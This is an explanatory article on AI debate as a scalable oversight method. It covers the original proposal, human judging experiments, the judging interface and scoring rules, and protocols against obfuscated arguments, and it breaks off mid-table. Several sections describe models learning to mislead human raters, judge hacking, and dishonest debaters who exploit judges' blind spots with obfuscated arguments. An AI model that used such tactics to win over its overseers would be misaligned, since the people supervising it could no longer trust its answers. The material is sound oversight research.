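# AI debate as an oversight method, and how its interface affects human judges

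## What is AI debate, and what problem is it meant to solve?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which one is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems on tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly. The hope is that each debater will point out the other's mistakes, so that the judge can reach a sound verdict on work they could not have checked alone. Whether this works depends heavily on the judge and on what the judge can read, ask and check before deciding.

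### Where training on human ratings runs out

The proposal responds to a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs or say which of two they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and then adjust the language model until its outputs score well with the reward model. This works as long as raters can recognise a good output.

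Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an output is correct (which may take experts with unlimited time to establish), what a rater with a few minutes thinks of it, and what the reward model predicts such a rater would think. Training optimises only the prediction. In a pilot study for their programming task, raters mostly judged a program by writing two or three simple tests for it, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for the problem. A program that handles easy inputs but fails on hard ones therefore gets the same reward as one that works. After the researchers trained small models on this reward and on similar ones for question answering, raters approved of the outputs more often, though the outputs were barely more correct.

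Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that raters may also prefer an answer because it is longer, more persuasive or closer to their own views, even when it is no more accurate. Training could instead reward only what a program can verify, but Liu and colleagues point out that an incomplete verifier will also accept outputs that fail the intended task. Many questions also can't be checked automatically.

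Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a supervisor can do unaided. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. They can judge others without being able to demonstrate them, such as a backflip in a robot's body. In the hardest tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. An AI system could be trained to point out these flaws, but a claimed flaw may be mistaken, and so may the objection to it. In a debate, the exchange of claims and objections continues until it reaches something a person can decide.

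Scalable oversight is the general name for methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably check unaided. Debate is one of several such methods. Another is iterated amplification, which breaks a difficult question into simpler ones and uses their combined answers to train a model, according to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

### One debate, from question to verdict

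In the original game, both agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a choice of holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading before the end could have felt sure of the wrong destination because they were missing one fact.

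In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) staged debates about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. In one debate, people stood in for capable AI systems as the debaters. The story, "The Cool War", is about a Russian spy named Pashkov, and the question was why he sold small arms to the Cubans. Debater A had to argue that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and debater B had to argue that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

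Knowing only the question, the judge gave each answer a 50% chance of being correct. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. A quoted a passage in which two Cuban agents, arrested over a cache of arms, complain that a fat little Russian has framed them. B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." That seemed decisive, and the judge moved to 70% for B, but also asked A whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov and how an ambulance was involved.

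A quoted a line in which Pashkov describes himself as short and fat, and explained that he needed the ambulance to swap places with an American colonel in a hospital. B quoted more dialogue from the arms sale. The judge, now at 60% for A, asked exactly how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. A answered with its last quotations, in which Pashkov drops an invoice he has lifted from the Cubans into a stolen car, and an officer later reports finding the car with an invoice for ammunition inside. B had no answer. The judge ended the debate at 99% for A, which was correct.

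Michael and colleagues scored each debater by $\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the judge's final credence in that debater's answer, meaning the probability the judge assigns to it. If the judge ended at 99% for A's answer and 1% for B's, A scored about −0.01 and B about −6.6. These scores don't sum to zero, but each debater still gains only by moving the judge away from the other. In a bigger departure from the 2018 proposal, Michael and colleagues assigned the answers, so that one debater always defended the wrong one and the experimenters could see whether the judge accepted it. Irving and colleagues let the agents choose their own answers, even the same one.

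### What debate has to beat

A judge who picks the right answer after a debate might have picked it without the debate. The simplest comparison is with a judge who answers the question without help from a debater or an adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) calls this the naive judge, and uses it partly to check whether the material was already in an AI judge's training data. With human judges, the comparison helps identify correct answers that come from prior knowledge or from wording that happens to hint at the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison without a separate group of judges, by having each judge pick an answer before reading the debate and again afterwards.

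When the judge cannot see the source text, though, an unaided judge is a very weak baseline for comparison. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that such a judge has less information than one who has read a debate full of quotations. An improvement could come from the quotations alone, not from the debaters arguing with each other.

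Consultancy is a protocol that researchers compare with debate. The judge talks to a single adviser, the consultant, who argues for an assigned answer. In most experiments, that answer is wrong half the time. Experimenters try to give the judge the same amount of material in both protocols, so that the only difference is whether the adviser has an opponent. Khan and colleagues, for example, allow a consultant 300 words per argument and each of two debaters 150, so three rounds produce at most 900 words in either protocol.

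Michael and colleagues also ran the Pashkov question as a consultancy, with the consultant defending the wrong answer. The judge questioned the consultant closely, even asking what a debater for the other side would quote. The consultant mentioned the arrest and the arms cache but left out the complaint about being framed. The consultant had also quoted Pashkov pocketing the invoice earlier, but never mentioned the scene where he plants it. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, suspecting that some evidence was still hidden. The researchers picked this pair of transcripts to show the contrast between debate and consultancy, so it doesn't indicate how often consultancy fails.

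Consultancy was designed as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person who cannot verify the answer hears from one expert who may be misleading them. But it may be too weak a baseline for a fair comparison, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, while an RLHF-trained model may well be right more often than that. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that beating such a consultant amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. That result is useful, but it doesn't show that debate is the best protocol available. Some experiments therefore also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Current models tend to choose the true answer, however, so the result depends on honesty that future systems may not share.

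### Making a judge who knows less

All these experiments need debaters who know more than the judge, and questions whose answers the experimenters know. One way to get both is the hidden-text setting, in which the debaters can read a source text and the judge cannot. The Pashkov story comes from QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues used its hard questions, which most people got wrong when they had 45 seconds to look at the story and everyone got right when they had unlimited time. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge barely helps the judge.

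This design is clean but narrow. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that access to a text is only one way a future model might surpass its supervisor. The judge in these experiments may reason just as well as the debaters. The gap in access also shrinks as the debate goes on. Samuel Bowman, a co-author of both studies, notes in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that the debaters quote from the story every turn, so a long enough debate would reveal the entire story, and the judge could read it and ignore the arguments.

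The alternative is to hide nothing from the judge and choose one with less skill or knowledge than the debaters. Carro and colleagues had a recent AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, debate scientific and technological developments before people with no expertise in them. Bowman's talk describes a harder test, GPQA, a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions written by people with PhD-level training. Experts from other fields get them wrong even with a search engine. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) uses AI judges, pairing weaker judge models with stronger debaters.

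This looks more like the situation debate is meant for, but it is harder to control. A judge may arrive with partial knowledge or a firm opinion, so Carro and colleagues record judges' beliefs beforehand. There is also no good way to measure the size of the gap. Carro and colleagues use the models' performance on general benchmarks, which they acknowledge is a limited measure.

### Deciding a case or training a model

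Debate can serve two purposes, which people often discuss together. It can help a judge decide the case at hand, as cross-examining an expert witness might help a jury. It can also produce the reward used to train a model, with the judge's verdict replacing the human rating in RLHF.

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. After training, their system can simply state its answer without a debate. During training, a model that predicts people's verdicts would judge most of the debates in their place. Irving and colleagues hope that a system that has practised against a capable opponent will give honest answers, because they claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise treats debate mainly as a way to label answers with rewards, and secondarily as a way to assist a person.

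If a judge favors confident prose, someone using debate to settle a single question may get that question wrong, but a model trained on the judge's verdicts can learn to write confident prose. Winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, instead of by being right, is called judge hacking.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues go further and argue that judge accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer, is the wrong measure for training. Suppose a judge simply believes whatever a model says. With a mostly truthful model that judge will be accurate, and will have supervised nothing. What should count, in their view, is how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They compute

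$$\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}},$$

where each $p$ is the judge's credence in the answer the model defended, in two separate conversations. If the judge ends up believing a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, so honesty pays, though lying still does rather well. For two identical debaters who write simultaneously the distinction mostly disappears, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever side one scores.

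Michael et al., Khan et al. and Carro et al. all measured human judges' verdicts on individual cases. None of them trained a model on those verdicts, so their experiments provide indirect evidence about debate as a training method.

### Protocol and interface

A debate's protocol is the set of rules for who speaks, when, for how long and for what reward. The interface is what the judge sees and can do on the screen. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the protocol let debaters quote a limited amount of the story word for word. The interface showed the judge which words really came from the story by highlighting them in yellow. Changing the protocol can change what the debaters write, but changing the interface may affect what the judge takes in even if every argument stays the same.

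Speaking order and length are part of both the debate's rules and its interface. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the rules had one side always speak first, and the interface made judges read the turns in sequence and wait a minimum time before moving on. After running pilots, Michael and colleagues had debaters write their opening statements simultaneously so that neither would frame the question for the other. Debaters took turns in later rounds, but the judge saw neither speech of a round until both were in, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed which debater was dishonest.

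A word limit restricts both what a debater can argue and how much the judge has to read. Carro and colleagues told their AI debaters to stay within 100 words a turn out of concern for the human judges' attention.

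## Why should the honest debater win, and what does that require of the judge?

The case for debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a liar should lose to a capable opponent. Irving and colleagues hope that at every Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only their own strategy, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

They also hope that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, will get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting model will be about as capable as one trained without safety measures. Either hope could fail. For example, two debaters might become honest, forget how to catch lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

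### One path through the tree

A judge reads only one debate, although the debaters could have had many others about the same question. To see why one might be enough, suppose that Alice can give a right or a wrong answer, and that Bob can raise one of two objections to it. If the judge makes no mistakes, the four possible debates end like this:

| | Bob raises his first objection | Bob raises his second objection |
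|---|---|---|
| Alice gives the right answer | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| Alice gives the wrong answer | Alice wins | Bob wins |

If Alice gives the wrong answer, Bob can choose between two objections. The first misses the flaw and the second exposes it, so he chooses the second and wins. Alice expects this, so she gives the right answer, and Bob cannot win whatever he says. The judge hears only one of the four possible debates, but the result depends on all four. With twenty moves and two options at each move, there are about a million possible debates, and the judge still hears only one.

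Debate works only if both players are strong. Irving and colleagues compare judging a debate to watching a game of Go. A novice can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner of a game between two experts probably played the better moves. Debate also requires the players to stick to one line of argument. If Alice proposes Alaska for the holiday, hears Bob's case for Bali and then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because she has abandoned the answer she was defending.

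### The comparison with PSPACE

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them, offers a way to describe how far this reasoning could expand the set of questions a judge can answer. Irving and colleagues replace the person with a fast algorithm $H$ that never makes mistakes. Working alone, $H$ can answer questions in the class P, where the number of steps needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one agent proposes a solution and $H$ only checks it, $H$ can also answer questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as large sudokus, which are hard to solve.

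Adding an opponent extends the reach again. With one answer and one objection, the judge can settle any question $q$ that has the form

$$\exists x\,\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1.$$

In words, there is an answer $x$ such that, for every objection $y$ Bob raises, the judge sides with Alice. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

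Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She then has to divide her count between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which Bob disputes. She divides the three into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the two. She divides those into one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the last claim, so Alice has to name the prime, and she says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

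The judge has done three small additions and tested one number. A range of a trillion numbers would take about 40 rounds. If Alice had said six from the start, Bob would have had nothing false to dispute.

Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy. It assumes that the judge never errs and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the lie. Later researchers have mostly tried to weaken these two assumptions.

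### The image experiment

Irving and colleagues tried the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to name a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. In each debate, two agents saw the whole image, and one claimed the true digit while the other claimed a false one. They took turns choosing and revealing pixels, which they couldn't lie about, until the judge had six or four, depending on the version. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better.

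The honest agent won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The judge had to choose between only two digits, which is easier than picking from all ten. But the liar tried all nine false digits on each image, and Irving and colleagues counted it as the winner if any of them convinced the judge.

When the liar could adapt the lie during the game instead of naming a digit in advance, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Successful lies also clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this was because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater therefore couldn't disprove an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where the 8 would have a stroke.

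Irving and colleagues also built a website where people can play a similar game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue in ordinary language about which it is, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. If Alice points to the cat's green eye and Bob says it is a blade of grass, Alice can ask why there is no green above or below it. In informal play, they found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, but they left a proper experiment to future work.

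The MNIST result compares debate only with random pixels, so a single agent choosing all the pixels might have done just as well. A more recent version of the experiment makes this comparison with a judge that sees 4 of an image's 36 cells. In the consultancy condition, one agent picks all four cells and names whichever class (a digit, for example) it can best persuade the judge to accept. In the debate condition, an opponent picks two of the four. The main measure is how often the first agent names the correct class.

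The experimenters also used quantilizers to vary how hard the agents tried to win. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks one at random from the top of the list. It plays perfectly if it considers only the top option, and randomly if it considers the whole list. Against a fixed judge trained on random cells, the consultant's accuracy fell as it optimised harder, dropping by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points between random and perfect play across six sets of images. Debate's accuracy stayed close to its level under random play. With perfect play, debate was more accurate than consultancy on all six sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

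Debate's benefit seems to have come mainly from limiting judge hacking. Averaging the fixed judge's guesses over all possible sets of four cells did almost as well, and debate never beat this average by more than 2.9 points. When the experimenters trained the judge on the debates or consultancies it would have to judge, debate lost its lead. On MNIST, when the judge could see which digit the agent had named, accuracy was about 94% under both consultancy and the best debate rules. The opponent had protected a naive judge from manipulation but didn't help a well-trained judge do better, contrary to the PSPACE argument's prediction. Images may be an unusually poor test of that argument, because a few random cells already give the judge a lot of information, much more than a few random lines from a book would.

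### Errors that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half of the range to dispute. Real debaters have limited computing power and may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this had become a serious problem in their human debates, many of which were about physics. They call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step.

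One example is RSA-2048, a very large number known to have prime factors, although nobody has found them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a number $X$ and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and that it has none above $X$. At least one of the claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one to dispute could also factor the number, which is far beyond anyone's ability. The honest debater can therefore say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

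Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than showing that factors exist. Their physics examples are more worrying. To build an argument like these, a dishonest debater looks for a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true even if their answer is wrong. They assert the claim, use it to support their answer, and then defend it with further claims of the same kind. After enough steps, they are either defending something true or have made several useful false claims, and they don't need to know which claims are false.

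The judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments for two of their physics questions, and one had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. To favor the honest side, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim. If a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a randomly chosen step will look fine 999 times out of 1,000, compared with every time in an honest argument. The judge would have to check a large share of the steps to tell the two arguments apart, and debate is supposed to save the judge that work.

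Barnes and Christiano trace the difficulty to experts' reliance on intuition. A physicist may be sure of an answer because they have solved hundreds of similar problems. An argument that a layperson could follow step by step would have to avoid those intuitions, so it might be very long, and the physicist's experience might not help them find a mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors or would stay correct unless it contained many of them. They give worked examples but don't measure how often debaters would win this way.

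### Two protocols that limit obfuscation

One response, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to have one debater, Alice, write out the complete reasoning behind her answer. The other debater, Bob, then points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This version relies on cross-examination, which lets a debater or the judge question copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. Barnes and Christiano had used a similar rule to stop debaters from changing what they meant halfway through a debate.

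If solving the problem takes $T$ steps, an honest debater can win using on the order of $T \log T$ steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A person answers a constant number of questions, however long the reasoning is.

The protocol also has a version for questions that people don't always answer the same way. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates that a person would agree about the flaw with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who agree about the flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

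Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long piece of reasoning, so the proof needs a condition to limit them. Let $M$ be the procedure that Alice carries out on input $x$, let $O(z)$ be a person's yes-or-no answer to question $z$, with 1 standing for yes, and let $O'$ be any other source of answers. For some number $K$, it must hold that

$$\left|\,P[M^{O}(x)=1]-P[M^{O'}(x)=1]\,\right| \;<\; K\cdot\max_z \left|\,P[O(z)=1]-P[O'(z)=1]\,\right|.$$

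If $K$ is 2 and no answer shifts by more than one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" moves by less than two points. If $K$ is 50, it could move by almost 50. The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$, so the method saves effort only when $K$ is small compared with the length of the task. Under this condition, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that percentage.

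The main drawback is that Alice must be able to write out an argument that people could check in full given enough time. For a large piece of software, that would mean explaining how and why every part works.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has the debaters go back to exploring only part of an argument, but changes their roles. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to assign each one a probability of being true, not find the false one. Alice must then pick a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

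This rule puts the burden on the debater making the argument. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give both of Alice's claims a low probability. To show that he was too pessimistic about one of them, Alice would need to know something about where the factors are. For software, the rule means Alice can't win with code that fails in a way neither debater can find. She has to supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if no single test is conclusive.

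The protocol guarantees that an honest prover with a stable argument can beat any estimator, and that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using about as much computation as the prover does. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Requiring stability excludes some correct arguments. If a true claim can be supported only by a long chain in which every link must hold, Bob can defeat it by doubting each link a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol provides no way to distinguish such an argument from a false one of the same shape. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

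### How much the judge has to read

If Bob points to a single step, the judge can ignore almost everything else. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little a judge needs to read. It defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must look at to decide correctly.

The proof again has Alice write out a whole calculation, this time as a series of simple steps that each combine two earlier bits. Bob names the step he disputes. The judge reads its location, then the two bits that went into it and the one that came out. For a calculation of $s$ steps this takes at most

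$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, or about 23 for a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. They also prove a lower limit. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read about 20 bits.

They describe 20 as roughly what a million-bit input would need, however complex the problem is. That is a little optimistic, since by their own formula a trillion-step calculation could take 43. More importantly, the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the mistake, and that the judge checks the disputed step perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between language models would need so little checking. If so, a judge's screen could show little more than the disputed step. In the experiments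 by Michael and colleagues, judges read whole debates and had to work out for themselves where the disagreement lay.

### When the judge is wrong

These proofs take human judgement as the standard of correctness. If people reliably give the wrong answer to the question at the end of a debate, the protocol will too.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues thought debate would work as the theory predicts if judges were good enough, but they didn't know whether people are. People are prone to belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may not be able to change the judge's mind. Judges may also struggle with debates they don't fully understand. In a dispute about a long mathematical proof, for example, a judge might have to decide whether one statement follows from three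 others, all full of unfamiliar terms.

How much an error matters depends on whether it is random or systematic. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict a fraction $e$ of the time, whatever the debaters say. A debater who would have won with probability $w$ before a perfect judge now wins with probability

$$(1-e)\,w + e\,(1-w) \;=\; e + (1-2e)\,w.$$

As long as the judge is right more than half the time, this still rises with $w$, so honesty is still the best strategy, though the judge's errors slow training. If the judge errs 20% of the time in the table of four debates from earlier, Alice wins 80% of the time with the right answer but only 20% with the wrong one, because Bob will still choose his second objection.

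Suppose the judge always falls for Bob's first objection to the right answer and never understands his second objection to the wrong one. Alice then loses with the right answer and wins with the wrong one, so at equilibrium she gives the wrong one, and more training only makes her better at defending it. Repeating the debate before the same judge wouldn't help, and a panel would help only if its members didn't share the mistake. Real errors may fall somewhere between this and random mistakes. A judge might have no bias towards either side but guess on certain topics, which would give a losing debater a reason to steer the debate towards those topics. Irving and colleagues compare this to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight to make the result less predictable.

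They list several possible remedies, including choosing people who judge well, training them and improving their instructions. They also propose finding out which kinds of question people can't judge and not using debate for those questions. Finally, they suggest that judges reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard and can defend that view, since an honest "we can't tell" does far less damage than a successful lie.

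A 2025 proposal changes the protocol instead. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob may mark up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all questions as ones where he doesn't trust human judgement, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would hold up even if people were wrong about any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions.

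The difficulty is deciding what "all questions" means. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions, almost all of them from the other 1%. Measuring the fraction over the questions that debates actually reach would avoid this problem, but then someone has to show that people are reliable on those questions. A narrow topic causes the opposite problem, because the relevant questions might be such a tiny share of the total that Bob could mark every one of them and Alice could never win.

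Bob also can't list every question he would mark. The proposal therefore freezes a copy of Bob at the start and resets it before asking about each question, so that it can't adapt to the debate. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions shows whether it marks too many. Bob must still work out in advance where people go wrong, which may be very hard.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a related assumption to do without the second debater. They object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth, and that neither condition may hold. Their main alternative applies to tasks whose result would stay the same even if a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers changed. A single system then has to prove its result to the judge, who checks a sample of the answers. In one version the number of checks is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$,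 so halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the checking. They suggest making tasks robust to such changes by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That should reduce scattered mistakes, but it won't remove a bias that most people share.

Only experiments can establish how often people err, and on what. Irving and colleagues proposed starting with people as debaters, in fields where the debaters have more time, information or expertise than the judge. Irving and Amanda Askell then made a broader call for experiments on human judges in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Irving also discussed the case for these experiments in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*.

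## What does a human judge see and do during a debate?

Michael and colleagues built a web platform for their debates at New York University that lets a judge follow the whole debate on one screen. The right-hand panel shows the transcript, with verified quotations in yellow. The left-hand panel lists the same quotations in the order they occur in the story, regardless of who used them or when. The judge can't open the story, so this list is the closest they get to reading it. They also have a box for comments, a place to enter a credence in each answer, and a bar chart of the score they would get for either outcome if they stopped now.

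Each quotation comes with numbers that mark its place in the story, so a judge can spot gaps. In the debate about Pashkov and the Cubans, debater B opened with two short excerpts from the arms sale and left out what came between them. The judge asked for the whole passage, didn't get it, and asked again. B finally quoted more of the missing part, in which Pashkov slips an invoice into his pocket. This supported debater A's account of how he framed the Cubans. In a closing comment, the judge also noted that all of A's evidence came later in the story than B's. Michael and colleagues didn't test the interface without this panel, so nobody knows how much it helps in general.

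A debater can write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. Two debaters can therefore reveal at most 500 characters of the story per round, or about 1.8% of a story of average length. By the end of a typical debate between people, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story.

### The judge's turn

The judge enters a credence and any initial thoughts before either debater writes anything. In 91% of debates this first credence was between 45% and 55%, as one would hope when the judge hasn't read the story. After each round, the judge updates the credence and can write up to 750 characters to the debaters, for example to ask a question, explain how they understand the story so far, or say what a debater would have to show to win. The debaters see both the comment and the credence.

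This gives debaters a chance to correct the judge. In the Pashkov debate, the judge leaned towards B partly because they thought A's evidence didn't mention arms. A replied that its quotation referred to "a cache of small arms", and at the next turn the judge admitted the mistake, blaming their state of mind the week before. Turns could be a week apart because participants could log in and take them whenever they liked, although the researchers also set aside times each week for debates to run almost live.

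The platform showed both speeches in a round at the same time, so that judges couldn't tell who was lying from how long a debater took. Otherwise, judges would have looked more accurate for a reason unrelated to the arguments. The platform also hid participants' names until they had filled in a feedback form. This was sensible because the same 19 people served as both debaters and judges, and a judge might have known a colleague's habits.

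When the judge ends the debate, everyone sees the correct answer. On the form, the judge then rates each debater's evidence, clarity and response to the other side, and says whether their own reasoning holds up in retrospect. Michael and colleagues were trying to find out how debate works among people who are good at it, so they wanted judges to learn from their mistakes. They also held regular sessions to go over debates and consultancies that had gone wrong. One piece of advice was to ask a consultant to extend particular quotations, or to quote from randomly chosen parts of the story that the consultant hadn't mentioned. The judges in this study were therefore much better prepared than someone seeing the screen for the first time.

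### What the pilots changed

Several of these rules came from pilots, which began in autumn 2022. The researchers first played all the roles themselves, then recruited members of the university's debate team.

In one early version, the judge stayed silent and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters couldn't tell whether their rebuttals had satisfied the judge, so an opponent could keep them arguing about the same point. Judges sometimes had basic misunderstandings that nobody cleared up. The debates also tended to end too early, because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. Michael and colleagues suggest that this was the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining what it's like not to know something. They responded by letting the judge comment and decide when to end the debate.

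The simultaneous opening statements were also meant to stop a dishonest debater from building a story around the honest debater's argument. Debaters then took turns, which made the debate easier to follow. They didn't always use the extra space when character limits were longer, and shorter limits sometimes made it hard to put together a complete argument.

These impressions from pilots are reasonable grounds for designing an experiment, but Michael and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the versions they dropped. Khan and colleagues later compared debates with and without comments from the judge and found the same accuracy in both.

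### Scoring the judge

At the end of a debate, the judge's score is

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the judge's final credence in the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times they chose to continue. The best possible score is zero, for being certain of the correct answer at the first opportunity to stop. A judge who stops there at 50% scores −1.

The logarithm is there to make honesty pay. Suppose a judge really thinks answer A has an 80% chance of being correct. Leaving out the charge for extra rounds, these are the scores for different credences they might report:

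| Reported credence in A | Score if A is correct | Score if A is wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 60% | −0.74 | −1.32 | −0.85 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −0.92 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −1.34 |

An honest report has an expected score of 0.8 × (−0.32) + 0.2 × (−2.32), or −0.72, and every other report has a lower one. Exaggerating to 95% gains a quarter of a point if A is correct but loses two points if A is wrong, which the judge expects to happen one time in five.

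The same holds for any belief. If the judge's true credence is $q$ and they report $p$, the expected loss from misreporting is

$$q\log_2\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

This is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise, so statisticians call the scoring rule strictly proper. The penalty for extra rounds doesn't affect the result because it is the same whatever credence the judge reports.

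Judges may have a reason to misreport their credences before the end of the debate, although Michael and colleagues argue that they don't. Only the final credence counts towards the score, and the debaters see the earlier ones, so a judge who is nearly convinced could claim to be undecided to get more evidence out of the leading debater. There is no sign that judges did this.

The scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Judges of debates between people scored −0.89 on average. Average scores in the study's other three conditions (consultancy with a person, debate between GPT-4 debaters, and consultancy with OpenAI's GPT-4) ranged from −1.16 to −1.24. Judges in those three conditions picked the right answer 74% to 80% of the time, but they would have scored better by entering 50% and stopping immediately. Someone who is right 80% of the time but always claims 95% averages −0.92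 before any penalty for extra rounds.

The researchers paid judges by the hour, regardless of their scores, and relied on a leaderboard of average scores to motivate them.

### When to stop

The penalty of 0.05 per round discourages judges from prolonging a debate until the debaters have quoted the whole story. The penalty doesn't apply to the debaters. If it did, one who expected to lose might make a worse argument just to end the debate sooner.

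A judge who is 80% confident in an answer and stops now has an expected score of −0.72. Another round is worthwhile only if it would raise the expected score, before the deduction for that round, above −0.67.

A judge can't reason that another round will make them more confident. If they really expected to be more confident after the next round, they should already be more confident now. A round is worth having when it could move the judge a long way in either direction. Here are three examples for a judge at 80%, in each of which the possible credences after the round average 80%:

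| Where the next round might take the judge | Expected gain before the charge | Worth 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
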